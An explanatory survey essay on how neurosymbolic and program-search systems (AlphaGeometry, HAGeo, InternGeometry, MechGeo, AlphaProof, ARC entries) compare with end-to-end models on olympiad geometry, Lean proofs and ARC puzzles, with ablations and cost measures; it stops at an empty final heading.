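# How neurosymbolic and program-search systems have performed against end-to-end models since 2024

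## What is being compared, and how a capability cost can be measured

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit structure, meaning rules, logic or programs that people can read and a computer runs exactly as written. Its main rival is the end-to-end approach, in which one trained network does nearly all the work. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger summarise the usual contrast between symbolic systems, which are rigorous but inflexible, and neural systems, which are flexible but lack rigour. Since 2024 both kinds have attempted many of the same mathematical problems and puzzles, so we can now ask how much capability a builder loses by requiring explicit structure, and whether that loss is growing or shrinking.

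The comparison matters to people who want AI systems they can inspect. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that a symbolic component leaves a trace that a person can follow and correct, and that it can enforce a formal requirement on every output. If adding such a component makes a system perform much worse, companies in a competitive market will probably leave it out. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post on what developers give up to make AI behave as intended, raises this worry about safety measures in general.

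### Three kinds of system

An end-to-end model is a trained network that takes a problem as given and returns the answer without using an outside symbolic component at run time. A translation app that turns a French sentence into English works this way. Nobody wrote grammar rules for it, and what it has learned about French is stored in millions of numerical weights.

A neurosymbolic system, or hybrid, combines a trained neural network with explicit structure. In Google Maps, for example, a neural network predicts the travel time along each stretch of road, and a routing system finds the route (DeepMind, 2020). The best-known hybrids in research are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for olympiad geometry, and AlphaProof, for formal proof.

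Program search means looking for a program that fits given examples or scores well on a test. Excel's Flash Fill, for instance, can complete a column after the user types one or two examples, such as "J. Smith" next to "John Smith". *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes small languages designed for these tasks and an algorithm that finds programs in them from the user's examples. Program search doesn't need a neural network, although in many recent systems a language model proposes the candidate programs.

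The borders are vague. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain that the field has no generally accepted definition and offer a strict one. In their account a neurosymbolic system computes

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω),

where φ is a logical sentence, ω is one way of assigning values to its symbols, l picks out the assignments that satisfy the sentence, b is the weight a network gives each assignment, and m is the measure that says how to add them up. Take the sentence "if I am happy, I have had coffee or a publication". Seven of its eight true-or-false assignments satisfy it, so if the network rates each of the three facts independently at one half, F is 7/8. A language model that sends proofs to a checker does nothing of this kind, yet most people would call the pair a hybrid.

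The computer scientist Henry Kautz drew up a looser scale of six types, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises. AlphaGo, the Go program, is type 2, a network that guides a symbolic search. But conventional neural networks count as type 1, so the scale does not separate hybrids from end-to-end models. It is more useful to distinguish between using symbolic tools at run time and using them in training, a distinction Marra and colleagues also make. A network that learned from machine-checked proofs but answers without symbolic tools is end-to-end. A model that writes and runs its own code is a borderline case.

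### Where the structure sits

A system can have explicit structure in four places: the language used to state the problem, the procedure that searches for a solution, the verifier that checks whether a proposed solution is right, and the form of the answer. Flash Fill has some in all four, while many systems have it in only one or two.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) surveys puzzle-solving systems that differ in which parts, if any, are symbolic. Jeremy Berman's entry runs a hand-written evolutionary search that generates candidates, tests them on the worked examples and refines them. Its candidates are instructions in plain English, so a neural network has to interpret them. E. Pang's entry follows a similar strategy, but its candidates are written in Python, which a computer executes exactly. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a tiny network from scratch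 on the one puzzle it is solving and reads off the answer, without a branching search or a readable program.

Theorem proving offers the opposite combination. A language model can write a whole formal proof in one pass, without an external search procedure, and submit it to a proof checker. The statement, proof and verifier are then explicit, but the process that found the proof is opaque.

These differences limit how far a result can be generalized. For example, if removing a search tree causes no loss in performance, that is not evidence about the value of a proof checker. The differences also matter for inspecting a system, because an explanation drawn from the symbolic part is faithful only to that part. As Marra and colleagues point out, it does not explain how the network produced the symbols.

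### Lean, small languages and ARC puzzles

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. In the line `example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`, the statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. Longer proofs combine many instructions like `rfl`, known as tactics. Lean runs the tactics to build an explicit proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks that object against the rules of the logic. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, bugs in the tactics therefore do not affect soundness, and separately written checkers can repeat the verification. A pass means only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in force. Whether that statement expresses the intended theorem is a separate question, as Lean's reference manual stresses, and a person has to settle it. It is easy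 to write the wrong statement, for example by overlooking that Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0 and that 0 − 1 is also 0 for natural numbers. The manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be "malicious", including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language made for one kind of problem, such as cutting and joining pieces of text. Its small size keeps the search manageable, since 20 operations allow 3.2 million sequences of five, while 200 allow 320 billion. Designers also favour operations that can run backwards. If the wanted output is "J. Smith" and the last step was a join, the search can split the output and look for a way to make each piece. *FlashFill++*, by Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, describes a restricted language of this sort as a key strategy for finding programs from examples. The restriction reduces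 coverage, the share of problems that the language can express. If a language cannot express rotation, for example, the search cannot find a program that rotates a shape. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) builds on a DSL by Hodel, who also wrote solutions to all 400 ARC training puzzles. Those solutions show that the language covers all 400, but not how many unseen puzzles it could express.

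ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet first published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, with up to 30 rows and 30 columns and ten possible colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as keeping only the largest shape and painting it red. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid exactly. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires knowledge beyond basics such as objects and counting. In ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 edition, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. The format suits program search because a solver can write a possible rule as a program and test it on the example pairs, though a program may fit those pairs by accident and fail on the new grid. The 2026 edition,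 ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid pairs with small interactive games.

### Four measures of the cost

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether safe AI systems could compete with unsafe ones, and distinguished how well a system performs, how much it costs and how soon it can exist. Adding coverage to these three gives four measures for evaluating explicit structure.

The score gap is the difference in score between two systems given the same budget, whether in money, computing power or time. If the budgets differ, the gap means little. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness by the company Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2. A harness is the software around a model that stores its notes, runs its code and selects its next input. With this harness, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Measuring the harness's contribution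 would require the bare model's score at $31 per puzzle.

The cost ratio compares what each system spends to reach the same score. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* favours this form because it converts a shortfall into money. A model that has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival has a tax of 100%. A variant in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) expresses the drop in performance as an equivalent amount of training compute.

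Coverage limits the score. If a system depends on a formal language that can state only 70% of the problems, it can't score above 70%, however large its budget.

A hybrid's shortfall can be measured as the number of months it lags behind end-to-end models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives a formula for models whose weights anyone can download, and it also works for hybrids. If a hybrid released on date D scores S, and T is the earliest date on which any end-to-end model scored at least S, the lag is D − T. If no end-to-end model has reached S, there is no T and the hybrid leads. The lag depends heavily on the test. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put downloadable models four months behind closed ones on its general capability index. On cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

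An invented example shows how the four measures can lead to different conclusions. A hospital has 100 rostering problems. A hybrid translates each request into a constraint language and passes it to a solver, while an end-to-end model reads the request and writes the roster. At a dollar per problem, the model solves 80 and the hybrid 66, so the hybrid's score is 14 points lower. To solve 60, however, the model needs 40 cents per problem and the hybrid only 2, which makes the hybrid 20 times cheaper. The constraint language can express only 70 of the requests, and this 70% coverage rules the hybrid out if every request must get a roster. The first end-to-end model to solve 66 at a dollar per problem came out three months before the hybrid, a lag most hospitals would not notice. The hybrid solves 66 of the 70 problems it can express, so the limits of the language account for 30 of its 34 failures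 and the solver for at most four.

AlexNot, which Case and Danger built without any neural network, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per puzzle. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Because the two sets of puzzles differ, the gap of about 11 points is rough, but they are unlikely to differ enough to account for a price ratio of more than 5,000.

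### What different kinds of evidence can show

Ablations, which remove or swap one part of a system, keep the rest the same and measure the change, are the best guide to cause. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions. They varied the hand-written rule that chose which earlier attempt to improve, and kept the language model, the hardware and a 24-hour limit constant. The widest gap between two rules was 2.71 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to +6.60, so they found no reliable difference. However, because designers tune a system around its parts, removing one can make it look more necessary than it would be in a system designed without it.

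Matched-budget comparisons test whole systems with equal resources. They help a buyer choose a system but are less useful for explaining why it won. Brilliantov and colleagues gave a minimal agent and four published harnesses the same time and hardware. With the open model GLM 5.2, the minimal agent earned medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best harness in 47.1%. However, the minimal agent spent about $12 per run on model calls, while AiScientist, one of the harnesses, spent about $2. Hardware made up most of the total cost for both, but matching only model spending might have changed the result.

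Contests with unmatched budgets rank lower as evidence, although they often have fresh problems and independent judges. They show that a certain kind of system reached a certain level by a certain date, but if one entrant had a thousand times another's budget, the order of finish is poor evidence about which design is better.

Reports of single cases are the weakest evidence. If a hybrid system solves one open problem, that shows it can happen, but the success rate remains unknown because failed attempts are rarely published. Usually, nobody has tried a rival system on the same problem with the same resources.

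### The moving baseline

None of these methods alone accounts for how quickly new models improve. A team may build a hybrid on the best available model and report a gain, but a few months later a new model with no added structure overtakes the hybrid. Readers can then cite the same results as evidence either that structure helps or that it is obsolete.

Comparisons of hybrid systems with end-to-end models use different baselines. Comparing a hybrid with the model inside it measures what the structure adds, while comparing it with the best bare model of the same date measures what a builder loses by insisting on structure. A further experiment, which teams most often skip, runs the old structure on the new model to test whether the gain lasts. Brilliantov and colleagues note that harnesses and the models inside them have improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.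 In their tests with the small model Gemma 4 31B, a tree-search harness had a higher average than the minimal agent, though the difference was within the margin of error. With frontier models, no harness significantly beat the minimal agent. Chollet and colleagues expect commercial AI systems to eventually incorporate the gains from general-purpose harnesses.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Strong models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose accuracy without a harness averaged 0.488 across four benchmarks. The harnesses added 0.275 on average, and the best of them lifted the small model above the full GPT-5.4 on every benchmark. Some of the gain comes from the stronger model's insight, saved as code. Accuracy was close to perfect on a benchmark that an explicit shortcut can solve, but where the reasoning was harder to write down, it was lower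 than with a human-inspired harness.

A later model may not always be able to learn to do what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers a student network of the same size as the original, trained on records of the original working inside its harness. The paper proves that in some settings, given standard assumptions about what the network can compute, no such student can learn to do without the harness. So the disappearance of one gain with a new model is weak evidence that every other gain will disappear too.

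## Tests of a deduction engine in olympiad geometry

Plane geometry is a good first test of the drawbacks of explicit structure, because several teams have run the same problems through systems that share many parts. The problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. A typical one describes a diagram and asks for a proof that, say, three points lie on a line. In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a hybrid system that came close to the average gold medallist on such problems, and its successor passed that mark in 2025. Other groups have since dropped the neural network, replaced it with a general language model, or moved the whole task into Lean.

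### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop between a symbolic engine and an algebra routine. A person first writes the problem in a small formal language of points and relations, such as "AB = AC" or "A, B and C are collinear". The engine then applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" wherever they fit, adds the results to its list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Between rounds, the algebra routine turns equal angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because both are halfway between a and c.

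If the goal is on the list, the proof is finished. If it isn't, a language model proposes one new point, called an auxiliary construction, and the engine runs again on the enlarged diagram. The engine cannot supply this point itself because its rules only relate points already in the diagram. There are infinitely many candidates to choose from.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine exhausts its rules without reaching the goal. The model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC, which adds the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. The engine can now show that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, because they have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD in common). Their angles at B and C are therefore equal, and since D lies on BC, these are the base angles of the original triangle. Whether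 a proof needs a new point depends on the rules, however. An ancient proof, usually credited to Pappus, compares ABC with its own mirror image ACB and adds nothing to the diagram.

The engine also produced the training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random diagrams, let the engine derive what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts needed to prove it. If a proof used a point that was not needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. This process produced 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with such points, without using any human proofs. The model is small, with 151 million parameters. During a search, the system keeps the 512 most promising sequences of new points and generates 32 continuations of each, for up to 16 rounds.

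### Ablations on the first 30 problems

Trinh and colleagues translated by hand the 30 IMO geometry problems since 2000 that their language could express, and tested AlphaGeometry on them. To compare it with people, they converted each contestant's mark out of 7 into a fraction of a problem. On that scale, the average silver medallist solves 22.9 problems and the average gold medallist 25.9. AlphaGeometry solved 25, while GPT-4, writing whole proofs in English, solved none.

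The geometric rules alone solved 7 problems, and the rules with the algebra routine solved 14. Adding the language model raised the total to 25. When GPT-4 proposed the points instead, the total was 15. Hand-written heuristics reached 18, using 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. On this evidence, the system with the trained model solved about seven more problems than it did with the best substitute. Weakening the trained model lowered the total less than replacing it did. The system still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, and also 21 when it kept 8 sequences instead of 512.

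*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablation on its own engine, which solves 16 of the 30 problems unaided. Removing either the algebra or the rules left the engine unable to solve any. AlphaGeometry's rules solved 7 without algebra, so the size of the loss depends on how the designers divided the work between rules and algebra.

### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, first widened the language used to state problems. The new version can express questions about the size of an angle, linear equations between angles or distances, and statements about what happens to one point as another moves. It also allows diagrams that can't be constructed one point at a time, for which a numerical optimiser finds the coordinates.

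Rebuilding the engine cut its average running time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The new engine can also handle two names for one point, which allows a common proof technique. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where a meets the circle, prove that X′ lies on b, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point.

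The new language models use the architecture of Google's Gemini and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Their input includes what the engine has already derived, which the first model did not receive. Several searches with different settings run in parallel. When one of them proves a fact about the original diagram, it adds the fact to a database they all share.

The second test set contains all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which became 50 when the translators split those with several parts. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50, compared with 40.9 for the average gold medallist and 27 for the first AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry 2 also handled the geometry problem in Google DeepMind's joint 2024 olympiad entry with AlphaProof.

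The new engine solves 16 of the 50 problems alone. The other 26 of the 42 that the full system solves need auxiliary points. If the model gives only its single most likely proposal, the system solves 2 of those 26. With 32 samples and no search tree it solves 9, with one search tree 22, and with the shared trees all 26. Most of the difference between 2 and 26 therefore comes from trying many proposals and letting the engine reject the failures. Chervonyi and colleagues also translated the training data into English, trained a model of the same size on it, and got the same solve rate as with the formal notation. When they asked their models for complete proofs without the engine, most steps were valid, but no proof was complete.

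The same paper gives a score of 0 out of 50 for two end-to-end models, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model. But *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two systems working entirely in natural language reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, with full marks on five of the six problems. The zeros therefore show how far ahead the hybrid was when o1 was current, but not how the two approaches compare today.

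### How much of the gain came from coverage

AlphaGeometry's original language can state 33 of the 50 problems, or 66%. Trinh and colleagues had reported 75%, but of a smaller pool that left out combinatorial geometry. The wider language can state 44, or 88%. A system's solve rate is its coverage multiplied by its success rate on the problems it can express:

- AlphaGeometry: 0.54 = 0.66 × 0.82
- AlphaGeometry 2: 0.84 = 0.88 × 0.95

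The solve rate grew by a factor of 1.56, the product of a 1.33-fold increase in coverage and a 1.17-fold increase in success on expressible problems. In natural logarithms, this is 0.44 = 0.29 + 0.15, so coverage accounts for about two thirds of the growth on that scale.

A direct count gives nearly the same answer. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 15 more of the 50 problems than its predecessor. Five of the 15 belong to the older set of 30, all of which the old language could express. The old language could express only three of the other 20 problems, and the first system had already solved two of those. So the first system could not take nine or ten of the 15 extra problems as input. Solving them required the wider language, but the engine and the model also had to handle the new relations.

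Most of the remaining failures also come from limited coverage. Six of AlphaGeometry 2's eight unsolved problems involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points, which its language cannot express. The other two need techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. The 95% success rate is specific to this set of problems, however. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested the system on 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for the olympiad but the organisers had not used. Its language could express all 30, and it solved 20.

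These coverage figures depend on people translating the problems. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems, or 66% of the full set, which equals the first system's coverage with human translators. However, an automatic pipeline took the 2025 olympiad's geometry problem in English and solved it in 20 seconds.

### Solvers without a neural network

Wu's method, from the 1970s, replaces geometric reasoning with algebra. It gives the points coordinates, writes the assumptions and the goal as polynomial equations, and checks whether the goal follows. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes 4x = 0, and the equality of the base angles becomes −2xy = 0. The second polynomial is the first multiplied by −y/2, so it is zero whenever the first is, which proves the result without using a midpoint.

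Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. Adding AlphaGeometry's engine, without its language model, raised the total to 21. Adding the full AlphaGeometry raised it to 27, because Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, object that the method uses a great deal of time and memory and that its proofs hold little interest for human readers. The first objection is partly right, because the laptop usually ran out of memory within five minutes on the problems it failed to solve. The second matters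 more to anyone who wants explicit structure in order to inspect a proof, because a page of large polynomials shows every step but explains very little about why the theorem is true.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the need for the neural network more strongly. Its faster deduction engine solved 25 of the 30 problems with random auxiliary points, as many as AlphaGeometry. The paper's full system, HAGeo, instead chooses points that look promising on a numerical drawing. For instance, it adds the midpoint of a segment if that midpoint falls on a circle that has no obvious connection with the segment. HAGeo solved 28 problems on one 64-core machine, whereas Trinh and colleagues used 10,000 CPU workers for AlphaGeometry, along with GPUs for its model.

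Duan and colleagues also compared the systems on 409 problems that people had graded for difficulty. Each system's engine had 90 minutes per problem and roughly the same number of runs. AlphaGeometry had an additional GPU and another 90 minutes for its model. AlphaGeometry solved 177 problems, random points 204 and HAGeo 263. On the 136 hardest problems, AlphaGeometry and random points each solved 15, and HAGeo solved 35.

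The engines differ, so this does not show that the trained model was no better than chance. The newer engine is about 20 times faster, so fewer runs hit the 60-second limit, and it can handle two names for one point. Duan and colleagues also had to cut AlphaGeometry's search from 512 sequences to 16 to fit the machine. Li and colleagues compare proposers more cleanly by listing results for several models with AlphaGeometry's original engine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash solve 17 problems, while AlphaGeometry's own model solves 21 after 20 million training examples and 25 after 100 million. The computing power still differs, because the AlphaGeometry scores come from its makers' much larger cluster.

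| Source of new points | Engine | Solved of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AlphaGeometry | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash | AlphaGeometry | 17 | Li and colleagues |
| Hand-written heuristics | AlphaGeometry | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Model trained on 100 million theorems | AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| None | Euclid-Omni | 16 | Li and colleagues |
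| Model trained on 100,000 theorems | Euclid-Omni | 22 | Li and colleagues |
| None | HAGeo | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| Random choice | HAGeo | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| Numerical heuristics | HAGeo | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| None | AlphaGeometry 2 | 15 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| Several Gemini-based models | AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

The four engines perform almost equally on their own, yet the same kind of crude proposal works much better with HAGeo's engine than with AlphaGeometry's. The most likely explanation is that good proposals and a fast, flexible engine can partly substitute for each other. A trained model is more valuable when each engine run is slow than when the engine can test thousands of poor guesses.

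Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of the first problem from 2020. One step relies on an unstated assumption that three points are collinear, so they count 24 problems as solved instead of 25. An engine that runs exactly as written can still contain an error, and AlphaGeometry's had no small, separately checked kernel like Lean's to verify its proofs. However, the proof was readable enough for someone to find the faulty step.

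### A language model that consults the engine

AlphaGeometry's model only proposes points. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave a larger role to a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The resulting agent, InternGeometry, reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to check. It uses the engine's result to plan its next step, for up to 200 steps per attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 44 of the 50, two more than AlphaGeometry 2.

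It needed only 13,000 geometry training examples, about 0.004% of AlphaGeometry 2's supply. The overall saving is smaller than this suggests, because general training and heavier computation at run time replaced specialised data. Its underlying model had already learned to reason from other data and is about ten times larger than AlphaGeometry 2's 3.3-billion-parameter model. An average attempt produces 89,600 tokens, so one problem takes about 23 million tokens if all 256 attempts run to the end.

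The ablations suggest that exchanging information with the engine works better than only choosing points. The agent solved 35 problems when it could add points but not test intermediate claims, 20 when it had to carry its full history instead of a compressed summary, and 22 before reinforcement learning on synthetic problems of rising difficulty. Zhao and colleagues had also strengthened the engine with extra theorems and support for double points, so the two additional problems can't be credited to the model alone.

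InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, and the six it failed are exactly the six that AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot express. Limited coverage is therefore the engine's only measurable drawback on this set. A similar system, SeedGeometry, solved 43 of the 50, including one of those six, an inequality from 2006. This suggests that coverage can be extended further, though each extension takes work. Chervonyi and colleagues list dozens of rules that their engine would need for inequalities alone.

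### Geometry in a general proof language

Instead of widening a special-purpose language, researchers can use one that already expresses nearly all of mathematics, such as Lean. This was not practical in 2024, because Lean's library had such gaps in geometry that many olympiad questions were impractical even to state, according to the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. By August 2026, Shen, Guo and colleagues had made this approach work in *MechGeo*, using general language models, Lean and ordinary computer algebra software, with no dedicated deduction engine.

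In MechGeo, a model first writes the problem in a small geometry language, and a fixed set of rules translates this into Lean. An agent then plans a proof and turns selected steps into polynomials. Algebra software searches for multipliers that combine the assumptions into the goal, like the −y/2 in the isosceles example. Lean checks the result, so a mistake in the algebra software cannot produce a false proof.

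With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two hours per problem, MechGeo proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the external algebra software, and 19 when its own tools for converting geometry into polynomials were also removed. Numina-Lean-Agent, a general agent for Lean, proved 44 with the same model and time, more than either reduced version of MechGeo, so the ablation probably exaggerates what a builder would lose by never having those tools. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 Sol made a larger difference than removing the tools, raising MechGeo's total from 73 to 175. Shen and colleagues ran the ablation on the weaker model, so it is unclear how much the stronger one depends on the algebra.

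MechGeo also attempted 43 past IMO problems. It proved 29 as its translator first wrote them and proved the other 14 translations false. Most of the false translations had left out a condition that human readers take for granted. For example, one problem from 2007 begins with a parallelogram, but the Lean version allowed all four corners to lie on one line. After experts repaired the 14 statements, MechGeo proved them all. Solutions to these old problems are easy to find online and may have been in the models' training data, but the system also translated and proved the geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad without human repair.

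Human reviewers missed some of these translation errors. Three experts reviewed 200 of the Lean statements and judged 157 faithful to the original problems. MechGeo then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157.

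## Lean provers trained by reinforcement learning

Lean covers far more of mathematics than AlphaGeometry's language, but it has no proof-finding engine comparable to AlphaGeometry's, so a person or a program must choose each tactic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to choose tactics by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success. In 2024 it solved three of the four problems that earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later provers still used Lean to check proofs but left more of the search to the neural network.

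### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

At each point in a Lean proof there is a tactic state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals. AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, reads this state as text. It then proposes six tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A toy theorem shows how a search uses both outputs. It states that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P:

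```
example : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The tactic `intro` gives the assumption "P and Q" the name h. Then `constructor` splits the goal into two, and each `exact` line closes one of them by quoting half of h. A search tree around this proof might look like this:

```
goal: ∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
└─ intro P Q h     new goal: Q ∧ P
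   ├─ exact h      error, because h has the wrong order
   ├─ simp [h]     proof complete
   └─ constructor  two new goals, both required
      ├─ goal Q: exact h.2   complete
      └─ goal P: exact h.1   complete
```

Lean runs every proposed tactic, and the search discards those that fail. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. If a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so the route through `constructor` has a penalty of three points although it contains four tactics, while the route through `simp [h]` has a penalty of two. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, counting only the longest branch encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

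The search adapts the method of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. It repeatedly walks down the tree from the top, and at each state s takes the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Here Q is high if the network expects a short proof after tactic a, π is the probability that the network gives to a, N counts earlier visits, and c and τ are settings. The second term raises the scores of rarely tried tactics. If the network estimates that n steps remain, Q equals 0.99^(n−1), which is 0.96 for five steps and 0.61 for fifty. The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* sets τ to 200, which makes π^(1/τ) almost the same for every tactic. Even a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.97. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it samples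 and its estimates of how many steps remain.

When a goal splits into several parts, the search works on the one that looks hardest, because the proof needs all of them. It also samples extra tactics at states it visits often. Once it finds a complete proof, Lean rechecks the whole file and confirms that the proof uses only three standard axioms.

Real proofs can be almost as short as the toy one. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·a^a·b^b·c^c·d^d is less than 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. AlphaProof proves this in two steps. It first uses a library theorem, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, to show that a^a·b^b·c^c·d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then proves the remaining inequality with `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for arithmetic, and a few hints. So the explicit structure includes a large library and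 some powerful small solvers as well as the checker.

### Training on 80 million translated problems

The network trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of tactic states and the tactics people had chosen for them, all from Mathlib, Lean's community library. Reinforcement learning needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini 1.5 Pro model to translate problems into Lean.

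Experts supplied about 2,500 translations of problems into Lean. The team expanded the training set to about 70,000 examples, mostly by generating new translations and keeping those that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to an expert's version. The finished translator turned roughly a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each.

On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator's chosen translation was correct 60% of the time (81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics). Translation errors do little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A scheduler picks one of these two tasks at random. It favours statements that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others, and increases the search budget after failures. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that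 Lean accepts, so no person or second model has to grade the reasoning.

Translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and the main reinforcement learning about 80,000, so more than half of this computing went into restating problems in a language that Lean can check. This is part of the overhead of using explicit structure, although it can be spread over any number of later problems once the prover is finished.

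The training reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 walks down the search tree, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more walks.

### What extra search and test-time training added

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also use test-time training. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and a program creates more by systematically changing the assumptions and goal. Promising variants are used to generate others for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of the network then trains on these variants and the original problem in the same way as before.

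Google DeepMind tested both methods on three sets of problems that people had written in Lean: the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of secondary-school competition problems; 258 non-geometry problems from past olympiads; and 189 held-out problems from the Putnam, a yearly competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

| Method | Computing per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
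|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the olympiad set, 360 times more search added 10.5 percentage points. Test-time training added another 14.6 points but used 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 4 points through search and 5 through test-time training, compared with 4.5 and 5.6 on the Putnam problems.

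Test-time training therefore kept improving results at a slightly higher rate than search had. It may be much better than search at 50 or 500 TPU days, because search alone might have stopped producing gains by then, but the benchmark results include no tree search at those budgets for comparison.

The gains also varied by subject. From the smallest budget to the largest, the solve rate rose from 45% to 73% in olympiad algebra and from 39% to 76% in number theory, but only from 11% to 20% in combinatorics. All these runs used Lean at every step, so comparing them does not show how much the checker itself contributes.

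### Provers that write whole proofs

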